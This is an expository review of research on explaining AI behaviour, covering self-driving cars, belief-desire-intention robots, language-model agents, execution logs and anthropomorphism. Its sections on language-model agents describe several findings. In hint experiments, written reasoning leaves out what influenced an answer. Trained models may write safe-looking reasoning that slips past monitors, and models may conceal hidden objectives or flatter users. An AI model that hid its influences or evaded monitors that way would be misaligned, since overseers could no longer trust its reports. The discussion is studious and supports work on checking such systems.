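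Zhang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on several tests of theory of mind. They also describe the method as interpretable, and a reader can see which goals and beliefs it compared and how it weighted them. But the probabilities come from a language model, and the record doesn't show how that model arrived at them. The score also rises with confidence, whether or not the answer is right. If drivers who intend to get past slow down as often as drivers who intend to stop, slowing is no evidence of either intention, and the probability of each should stay at 0.5. A program that wrongly estimated the probabilities of slowing as 0.8 for one intention and 0.3 for the other would report 0.88 for the first after two steps.

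## How people explain the behaviour of a self-driving car

An observer who has worked out what a car is doing may then have to explain it. She could say that it stopped to let people cross, that it stopped because people were on the crossing, or that it would have driven on if the crossing had been empty. Designers need to know which of these explanations people give, which they prefer to receive, and whether the answers change when the car drives itself.

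### Reasons and causes

An observer who takes the intentional stance, which Dennett described at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), expects a system to do whatever would serve its supposed goals if its supposed beliefs were true. Her predictions can be right even if she knows nothing about how the system works, because a goal can stay the same while the means change. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who intends to drive home. If her usual route is closed, she takes another, so her intention predicts where she will end up better than her habits do. Miller contrasts Romeo, who would climb or knock down a wall between him and Juliet, with iron filings, which would stop at a wall between them and a magnet.

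People take this stance towards everyday machines too. They say that a laptop "won't talk to the printer" without supposing that it is sulking.

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied what people say when they explain behaviour. In his theory, as Miller summarises it, they first separate intentional from unintentional behaviour. An act is intentional if the person wanted some outcome, believed the act would bring it about, formed the intention to do it, and acted with the necessary ability and awareness. People explain unintentional behaviour only by its causes, but they have three ways of explaining an intentional act. The examples in this section apply his theory to the braking car.

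| Type of explanation | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs, desires or values on which the agent acted | "It thought the cyclist might swerve and wanted to keep clear of him." |
| Causal history of reasons | The background to those reasons, such as personality or culture | "That manufacturer makes cautious cars." |
| Enabling factor | What allowed the act to succeed | "It has very good brakes." |
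| Cause (unintentional behaviour only) | A physical event or a habit | "It skidded on ice." |

English speakers ask about someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not about "his causes" for falling over. Explanations that cite reasons also present the agent as rational, while those that cite background factors need not. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) points out that explanations that cite reasons assume the agent acts efficiently, as inverse planning does.

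People's judgements about intention depend on more than the agent's state of mind. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which Miller retells, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care that it will harm the environment. Of the people who read it, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although he was just as indifferent. One explanation is that people see intention more readily in behaviour that breaks a norm. If so, they might be more likely to think that a self-driving car ran a red light intentionally than that it stopped at one intentionally.

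### Fourteen scenes and four prompts

Malle developed his theory for explanations of people. To study explanations of a car, Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 animated scenes, 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, in which a blue car merges, overtakes, gives way or brakes. In the first study, 54 people in the United States watched seven scenes each. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and gave them four prompts, which they could answer in any order:

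- **Descriptive:** describe what the car did.
- **Teleological:** explain why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal.
- **Mechanistic:** explain how the scenario influenced it to take these actions.
- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one scene, without learning the car's destination, and judged 13 of the written answers to it. The researchers left out the descriptive answers. Participants scored how far each answer concerned the car's goals, the other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. The last three scores were closely correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

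In one scene, the car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view. Once the view is clear, it stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The table lists paraphrases of some of the answers, with their average quality scores out of 5.

| Prompt | A high-scoring answer | A low-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
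| Mechanistic | Two waiting pedestrians influenced it to stop, and the sharp turn required it to slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once instead of stopping (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit people (2.13) |

Judging by the raters' scores, 73% of the 986 answers combined at least two forms of explanation. One person wrote that the car saw the crossing and slowed, then stopped for the pedestrians to cross. Gyevnar and colleagues count seeing the crossing as a mechanistic cause and letting people cross as a purpose. In Malle's theory, seeing the crossing could also be part of a reason, because it is how the car would come to believe that the crossing was there. Some of the "mechanistic" answers therefore treat the car as an agent.

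Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) also mentioned the car's goals or intentions, although the prompt hadn't asked about them. The count is rough because the researchers searched for phrases that suggest purpose. "Wait to" accounted for 78 matches, and "have to", which was also on the list, can express either a traffic rule or a goal. The people describing the car were also answering a prompt about its goal, which may have encouraged them to mention the goal in their plain descriptions.

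### What the raters liked

Raters scored answers to the mechanistic prompt 0.10 higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt, and answers to the teleological prompt 0.09 higher. These estimates come from a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenes, answers and raters. Both differences are statistically reliable but small. Since the mechanistic answers did just as well as the teleological ones, these results are no reason to prefer explanations by purpose to explanations by cause.

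The stronger evidence for purpose is that raters scored an answer's quality higher the more it seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, even if the writer had been answering one of the other prompts. Perceived purpose was the best predictor of quality, ahead of how much an answer mentioned other road users or the road layout. But the same person gave both scores, so someone who liked an answer may have marked it generously on everything, including its attention to goals. The study can't separate this effect from a real preference for goals.

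Raters also said whether each answer would help them judge when to trust the car. The prompt made little difference to these ratings. Mechanistic and teleological answers both had an advantage of 0.04 over counterfactual ones, though the margin of error for the teleological answers included zero. Nobody tested whether any of the answers helped people predict what the car would do, which would matter more to a driver than whether the answer was satisfying.

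The comparison was also somewhat unfair to counterfactuals. Writers had to describe a change that would alter the car's behaviour, but raters judged the answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did. In some scenes, writers struggled to think of any change. Counterfactual answers were the longest on average, at about 25 words. Longer answers generally scored better, but extra length helped counterfactual answers less.

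The prompt was only for counterfactuals that change the cause, such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." A counterfactual can instead change the action, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them", which reveals the reason for stopping. The experiment is weak evidence about how people would rate explanations that consistently took this second form.

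### What the word "self-driving" changed

Half the writers read throughout that the vehicle was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only that it was a "car". The label made no significant difference to the quality of their answers or to how much purpose raters saw in them. A Bayesian comparison favoured the model without the label by about 50 to 1, which is evidence that the label had no effect on the writing, not just a failure to detect one.

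Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like explanations in terms of goals equally, whether the agent is a person or a machine. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because raters were never told that a human was driving. Every question about quality called the vehicle a "self-driving car". The result shows only that writers produced equally purposeful and equally good explanations whether the vehicle was labelled a "car" or a "self-driving car". That comparison is also imperfect, because "car" doesn't mention a human driver, and some writers may not have thought about who was driving.

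Gyevnar and colleagues say that people may just find it convenient to reason as if cars had minds, so the result also doesn't show that people think cars have them. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) argues that attributing a belief to a robot can't consist in saying a sentence about it. For example, John can think, without saying so, that a robot believes some object is a toy horse, and if he does say it, he doesn't stop thinking it when he stops talking. The driving experiment recorded what people wrote, which is indirect evidence of what they believed about the car.

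Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, found that people talk about household robots in a similar way. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and asked how they would expect it to explain ten actions, mostly household chores. The robots scored about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100 for human likeness. Participants' explanations referred to mental capacities such as knowing, wanting or perceiving in 64%, 72% and 74% of cases respectively. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.18), and the researchers did not correct for the many tests they ran.

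These percentages partly reflect generous coding. "The fridge was empty" counted as a reference to perception, although it mentions no mental state, while an explanation that the robot's sensors were triggered did not count. Only four of the 1,800 explanations cited a feeling. Kopecka and Such also compare their results with an earlier study in which people who were asked directly about robots' mental capacities attributed them only to robots that looked human enough. So the same person might explain a robot's chore by what it "knows" but deny, if asked, that it has a mind.

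### Why counterfactuals did better for simple programs

Earlier studies had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) showed 16 decisions by an app to 177 people. About half of the participants saw the app judge whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and the rest saw it judge whether a chemical was safe to handle. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read causal explanations, such as that she was under the limit because she had drunk little.

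Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two groups did equally well at predicting the app's decisions in 16 new cases. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this study when they claim that counterfactuals make a system easier to predict, but its results don't support that claim.

In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. The difference in rated helpfulness was no longer statistically significant, but those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions overall. Counterfactuals helped more when the outcome was good, and causal explanations helped more when it was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help by mentioning the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this for someone who was under the limit, and a causal explanation does it for someone who was over.

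Gyevnar and colleagues think their result differs because a self-driving car is more complicated. Simple rules can determine whether someone is over the limit, and a counterfactual about one input helps to show how those rules work. A self-driving car is complex enough that people treat it as an agent, so they look for its goals, and a counterfactual that only removes the pedestrians doesn't mention those goals.

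This is plausible, but neither team varied the system's complexity while keeping everything else the same. The materials also differed, since Celar and Byrne changed only the wording of the explanations between groups, whereas the prompts in the driving experiment led people to write about different things.

Counterfactuals may also appeal more to people who can act on them. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of events in smart environments, with 17 participants. In some scenes, participants could learn from the counterfactual what to change to get a different result. In another, they couldn't change any relevant condition, and the two explanations differed only in wording. People watching a video of a car also can't change conditions such as the presence of pedestrians, unlike a drinker, who can drink less next time.

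### Robots that cite their own beliefs and goals

Some robots store goals explicitly and can refer to them. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software keeps a list of beliefs about its surroundings, a list of desires (goals), and a library of plans. When a goal becomes active and the conditions for one of its plans hold, the software commits to that plan, which becomes an intention.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) generates explanations from a tree that links each goal to the plans and actions that can achieve it. In his example, an agent that wants coffee can use a staff card to get some from the kitchen, visit its colleague Ann if she is in her office, or go to a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

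If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the program works up the tree from that action. It collects the goals above the action, the conditions that held or failed at each choice, and the agent's preferences among the available options. The full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
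- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only the two parts of the explanation that bear on that choice: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

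He then tested the explanations on 104 people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios and the full one in another two, with no clear preference in the rest. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people given full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. The trust results come from a selected group, because Winikoff excluded 57 of the 161 responses, 27 of them for inconsistent answers about trust.

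A contrastive explanation can also use the wrong foil. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which people may have wanted to know.

In another study of BDI robots, stating only the robot's goal was almost useless as an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people at universities about a kitchen robot that behaved unexpectedly. In one situation, a user tells the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation.

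| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances, such as being unable to open the dishwasher with full hands | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only a specific action | 1.53 |

The user had given the robot its goal, so hearing it again didn't help her understand why that goal led to the dishwasher. In the driving experiment, raters didn't know where the car was going, so they could learn something from an answer that mentioned its goal.

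Wang and colleagues used their findings to design software that decides when the robot should explain itself. For each action, the program keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the program explains it and then adds it to the list, so it doesn't explain the same step every time.

### Satisfying explanations that may be false

Satisfaction ratings don't show whether an explanation is true. The blue car was an animation, so there was no driving software for an explanation to describe correctly or incorrectly. With a real car, an explanation can fit the behaviour but misdescribe the system. In the track test described earlier, "it stopped to avoid the cyclist" would have been true of the emergency brake but not of the path planner.

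People also misidentify goals in experiments where the researchers know the right answer. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of game-playing agents trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. Participants had to identify each agent's goal, such as surviving, eating dots or losing its lives. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose its lives. One method explained an agent by showing which features mattered to its neural network. Participants who saw these explanations consistently mistook one goal for another.

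What people already know may affect whether they notice a false explanation. In two further experiments, Celar and Byrne made all the apps' decisions and explanations wrong. Participants found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, probably because they could see that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep anyone under the limit. Few passengers know enough about a car's planner to reject a false account of its goals.

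Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could describe the car as if it were a person who had made a choice, to draw attention away from the people who designed it.

Some systems have goals that an explanation can report accurately. If a car's planner represents a destination and compares possible actions by how well they serve it, the goal is part of the computation. Gyevnar and colleagues see people's preference for explanations that mention goals as a reason to build cars this way. The coffee agent's explanation can be faithful because the goal of getting kitchen coffee is part of the same tree that the program uses to choose its actions.

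Some parts of these explanations are better supported than others. In the basic version of Winikoff's method, the program infers the agent's preferences from its choices rather than looking them up. If the agent chose kitchen coffee when shop coffee was also available, the program reports that it preferred kitchen coffee, which adds nothing to the fact of the choice. Winikoff notes that programmers can add values to the tree to give a more precise reason. Beliefs have a different limitation. If a planner gets its information from a neural network that processes camera images, it can correctly report that it believed the crossing was empty, but not why it believed that.

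Miller suggests that a system could have a separate "model of self" that it uses only to explain its decisions, and that this model might just approximate how it makes them. Designers could use such a model to give a goal-based explanation of a network that has no explicit planner, but people might find the explanation satisfying even where the model is wrong.

When a program has no goals of its own, an explanation can cite the goals of the people who use it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a refused credit applicant, who might reasonably expect to hear about the bank's financial goals as well as a score for each input. This explanation attributes the goals to the bank, which is responsible for the decision, rather than to the scoring program.

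## Explaining language-model agents by their stated reasoning and action records

A language-model agent can give reasons for its actions even though no programmer has written out its goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls (such as a web search or a booking system) and feeds back the results until the task is finished. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. An agent rebooking an airline passenger might write "The customer wants to arrive before noon, so I'll look for an earlier flight" and then call the search tool.

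All three kinds of research apply to that sentence. It reads like a reason a person would give, with a desire and an action that serves it. The passenger may rely on it in deciding whether to accept the new flight. Since a neural network produced it, researchers can also ask whether it matches what the network computed. The sentence might help the passenger choose a good flight but leave out why the model picked that one.

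The harness can also keep a log of every tool call and its result. Like MYCIN's history tree, this log comes from the program that ran the steps, so it doesn't depend on the model describing itself correctly. But it shows only what happened between calls to the model, not how the model chose each action.

### Hints that the reasoning may not mention

Researchers can test written reasoning without looking inside the network, by planting something that they know affects the answer. A hint experiment works like this:

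1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question with a hint added, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the professor.

Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch, though researchers need to repeat the questions because a model's answers can also vary by chance. If the stated reasoning supports C with facts from the question and never mentions the professor, it is unfaithful, even if every sentence is true. A reader would think that the model and the professor had reached the same answer independently.

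Barez and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2026 as evidence that a model's explanations may reflect how people usually explain their reasoning rather than how the model reached its answer. Training rewards models for fluent and helpful text, which need not describe their reasoning accurately. For example, a model that has memorised an answer can still write a plausible derivation of it.

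A hint is a rather special case because a model can copy the answer without working it out. An agent that has to compare a dozen fares under three sets of rules may need the written steps to get the right result, which would make them harder to leave out. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 which suggests that explanations may be more faithful when the task requires reasoning. A model that conceals hints might therefore still write a fairly complete account of a long calculation, but it could leave out a small influence on the result, such as a note in the prompt that favours one airline.

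Training can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues warn that models may learn to write safe-looking explanations that don't trigger safety filters. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then flag less of it, even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

### Checking a model's report about itself

The passenger can also ask the agent afterwards why it chose the 9:40 flight. Barez and colleagues call research that uses a model to explain itself "introspective interpretability". Its main attraction is that anyone can do it in a chat window, without access to the model's internals. Some researchers also think a model may have information about its own workings that is hard to get from outside.

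The answer can be wrong in several ways. The model may make up a coherent story, or express more confidence than its accuracy justifies. It may give a different explanation when the question is reworded, or agree with whatever explanation the question suggests, as in "Did you choose it because it was the cheapest?" A model trained to please users might give the explanation they would like best, and one with a hidden objective might conceal it.

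Barez and colleagues recommend four checks. The table applies them to an invented case in which the agent reports that it chose the flight for its price.

| Check | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Raise the price, or alter the internal features that represent it, and see whether the choice changes |
| Other methods | See whether probes or circuit tracing also find that the model used the price |
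| Consistency | Ask again in different words, and several times in the same words |
| Calibration | Compare the model's confidence in its explanations with how often they turn out to be right |

Intervention gives the strongest evidence because it tests whether the price made a difference. Consistent explanations are much weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same false one every time.

Even a correct report might only be a good guess. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had reported that it connected Dallas to Austin through Texas. The experiment in which researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" would support that report. But anyone who knows the geography would give the same explanation, so the report wouldn't show that the model had any access to its own workings. A better test uses a case where the real process differs from the obvious one, such as when a model copies a professor's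 answer.

Training can improve models' self-reports. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives reported them with high accuracy, but still regard self-reports as fairly weak evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses and deciding which outputs to investigate. A model's denial can't establish that it has no hidden objective.

### Feature attribution and action records compared

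An investigator can check a log of an agent's actions without relying on the model's honesty. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations based on logs with feature attribution. They argue that attribution suits a single prediction, whereas people who use agents want to know where a long series of actions went wrong.

The researchers began with single predictions from two small models that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. In SHAP's summary of one classifier, "software" counted towards IT and "accounting" against it. The researchers then altered the inputs slightly and measured how much the ranking of words by importance changed. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

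The higher figure shows only that the scores are stable, though Chaduvula and colleagues treat it as a sign that attribution is reliable here. In the 2018 randomisation tests, some saliency maps barely changed when researchers erased everything the network had learned, so stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

The agent logs came from two sets of tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service requests, and another based on GPT-4.1 carried out 33 tasks on the web. GPT-5 then read each log, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

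| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions did not fit the request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Did not keep to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Did not notice or recover from an error | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the situation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. An agent might move a passenger to a new flight and later act as if she were still on the old one. Chaduvula and colleagues think such mistakes build up unnoticed until the agent can no longer recover.

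Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. In the paper's abstract, the problem is described as reducing the probability of success by 49%, which is the relative drop; the absolute drop is 36 percentage points. "Reducing" is also too strong because it implies causation, and a complicated request could make an agent more likely both to lose track and to fail. The researchers acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

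The paper's counts of failed and successful runs are inconsistent. The percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With six problems and only 50 runs, one problem could also stand out partly by chance.

Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors, perhaps made by agents attempting more complex actions. If so, someone who took a flag for incorrect tool use as the reason a run failed would often be wrong.

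The web tasks provide much weaker evidence because the agent succeeded at only 2 of the 33 (6%, although the paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%). GPT-5 flagged an unsuitable choice of tool in 48.4% of the failures and in neither success. The researchers call this kind of mistake decisive, but two successes are too few to support that claim.

To apply attribution to the airline runs, the team reduced each run to six yes-or-no answers, one for each problem. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these answers and explained its predictions with SHAP. The answer on whether the actions fitted the request had the highest average SHAP score (0.47), followed by the answers on losing track of the situation and using tools incorrectly (both about 0.42).

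These scores explain the regression's predictions, not the agent's behaviour, so an airline can't use them to find the step at which a particular booking went wrong. But no method could have found that step from six yes-or-no answers, because the team had removed the order of events before applying SHAP. The team also didn't try attribution on the agent's individual choices, which they say could be informative if it accounted for the tools available and what the agent knew at the time. The experiment therefore shows that scores for a prediction can't replace a log, but it doesn't show that attribution is useless for agents. The log-based method also needs more testing, since the paper doesn't compare GPT-5's flags with human judgements or with faults whose location was known.

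Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation of an agent should always come with the evidence for it and some check of its reliability, such as replaying the run. They also recommend comparing what the agent wrote with what it did. If it wrote that it would check the fare rules and the log contains no such step, the reasoning was misleading. However, this comparison wouldn't expose a hint that the agent used but didn't mention. An agent that chose a flight because of a note in its prompt could make the same tool calls as one that chose it for the price.

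### Turning a log into an explanation

A log can be far too long for a passenger, or even an engineer, to read. The important step may also come well before the visible failure, because an early error can spread through all the steps that depend on it (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Agentic Systems*). In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) developed a method that turns the log into a structured report and then into a short narrative.

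A language model first divides the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it then gives a provisional yes or no on whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and on whether the log contains evidence that it is. The model must cite a specific log entry for every "yes", and ordinary code discards any "yes" without one. The table shows the main outcomes for an invented request for a flight that arrives before noon and includes a free checked bag.

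| Agent treats the requirement as settled | Log contains evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It books a flight after the search tool shows an 11:10 arrival |
| Yes | No | It books without looking up the baggage rules |
| No | Yes | It keeps searching for baggage rules that it has already found |
| No | No | It has not yet looked for the baggage rules |

The method uses the agent's next actions to infer what it assumes, much as viewers of the food-truck animations used the student's route to infer what he believed. It also separates tool results from the agent's own statements. If the agent writes "bags are free on this airline" and then books a flight, the report marks the requirement as supported but labels the agent as the only source of support. A reader who overlooked that label could mistake an unfounded claim for evidence.

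Vineis and colleagues produced reports for 548 runs in which agents answered questions with the help of tools such as web search. For 32 of these runs, a person worked through the original log and filled in the same kind of report by hand. On average, the method's reports correctly reproduced 81.6% of the requirements in the human version, compared with 6.1% when the researchers prompted the same language model to fill in the whole report at once.

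The gap is probably smaller in practice than it looks, because a single wrong detail, such as a pointer to the wrong piece of evidence, made an entry count as an error. Human evaluators judged 87% of the narratives based on the low-scoring reports to be at least partly faithful to the log, compared with all of the narratives from the full method.

The more worrying result came from asking a language model to summarise the log directly, as a busy user might. The evaluators judged 46% of those summaries unfaithful but thought 73% contained the essential information, so a summary can seem complete and still misreport what the agent did.

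A narrative is "faithful" here if it matches the log, so it could describe every search and booking correctly and still repeat a false reason that the agent wrote along the way. The method also can't explain anything the harness didn't record, and it doesn't check whether the agent's final answer was right. Vineis and colleagues intend the narratives for end users, but they measured how people rated them, not whether the narratives helped anyone decide when to trust an agent.

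Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about using one language model to judge another, as Chaduvula and colleagues did. Of the direct summaries that both the evaluators and a language model rated, the evaluators approved of the overall quality of 22%, while the language model approved of 83%. That model wasn't GPT-5 and had a different task, so GPT-5's flags may be more accurate, but someone should check them.

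### What companies ask for

A company that runs thousands of agents may first need to find out which agents it has. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Both work at Credo AI, an AI-governance company with a commercial interest in the subject.

The interviewees worried about agents that employees had created without much supervision, and about agents calling other agents that nobody had approved. In an example from health care, an employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent that inherits her permissions, then shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can then see the records through the agent.

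An investigator who wanted to know how the colleague saw those records would find the answer in the list of permissions and would learn little from a saliency map or a circuit. The interviewees therefore asked for an inventory of agents, a card for each one (with its owner, its tools, what it may do alone and proof that it has no more access than it needs) and a diagram of the connections between agents. For agents already running, they wanted a record of each decision and of the permissions in force at the time. They also wanted a "kill switch", which is a means of control rather than an explanation.

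In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated safeguards that automatically block an agent from breaking company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources. Like the physicians' ratings in the MYCIN survey, these ratings measure how important respondents thought the features were, not whether the features had led to better decisions.

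These audit trails often include the agent's written reasoning. Interviewees called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults because they show "the reasoning steps the agent took". An auditor can reasonably rely on the tool calls, which the harness recorded, but needs to apply the checks described above before treating the written reasoning as the cause of a decision.

### Why people attribute minds to chatbots

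Most people who use a chatbot see only the conversation, not the log or permissions. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that conversation is especially likely to suggest a mind, because until recently almost nothing but people could converse. They compare seeing a mind in a chatbot to seeing a face in a cloud. Even before language models, users credited ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with understanding and empathy.

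People can attribute agency to a machine, such as planning and self-control, or experience, such as pain or pleasure, and psychologists often distinguish the two. A passenger who takes the intentional stance can expect an agent to keep looking for morning flights because it "wants" to get her there by noon, without thinking it would be disappointed if it failed.

Freire and colleagues cite evidence that many users are willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to language models, and that more frequent users attribute more. "Some degree" could mean anything from a slight suspicion to a firm belief. Frequent use may lead people to attribute more experience to the models, or people who feel that they are talking to someone may come back more often.

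Specialists have been much more sceptical. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. That was before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability that AI systems with subjective experience existed was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

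The disagreement about consciousness is partly about what consciousness depends on. If the right organisation of information processing is enough, a computer could be conscious in principle. David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes that possibility seriously, argues that current language models lack important features, including unified agency. Others think consciousness may depend on being a living body that maintains itself, in which case a program could reproduce all the relevant behaviour and feel nothing.

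Researchers also dispute whether language models have intentions or knowledge. One argument is that a model has no intentions because it has no goals of its own to communicate. A reply is that it may have intentions in a weak sense, because it selects from many possible outputs. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large choice of outputs is enough for it to have intentions.

Critics of the idea that language models have knowledge argue that a system trained only on text has no access to the things words refer to. The best evidence against this argument comes from a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. This shows that training on prediction alone can produce a usable internal model of a situation. Freire and colleagues reply that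 such representations don't amount to understanding in the human sense. That may be right, but the Othello result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models represent nothing beyond the words (or moves).

Freire and colleagues conclude that fluent conversation isn't enough evidence of human-like experience, and they recommend judging each capacity separately. They favour Murray Shanahan and colleagues' suggestion to treat a chatbot's remarks about itself as role-play. On this view, "I'm sorry to hear that" is a line that suits the part of a helpful assistant.

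A chatbot's statement that it has feelings is harder to validate than its statement that it chose a flight because of the price. Researchers can raise the price and see whether the choice changes. To test the report of a feeling, they would first have to agree on which internal state would make it true, and theories of consciousness differ on this.
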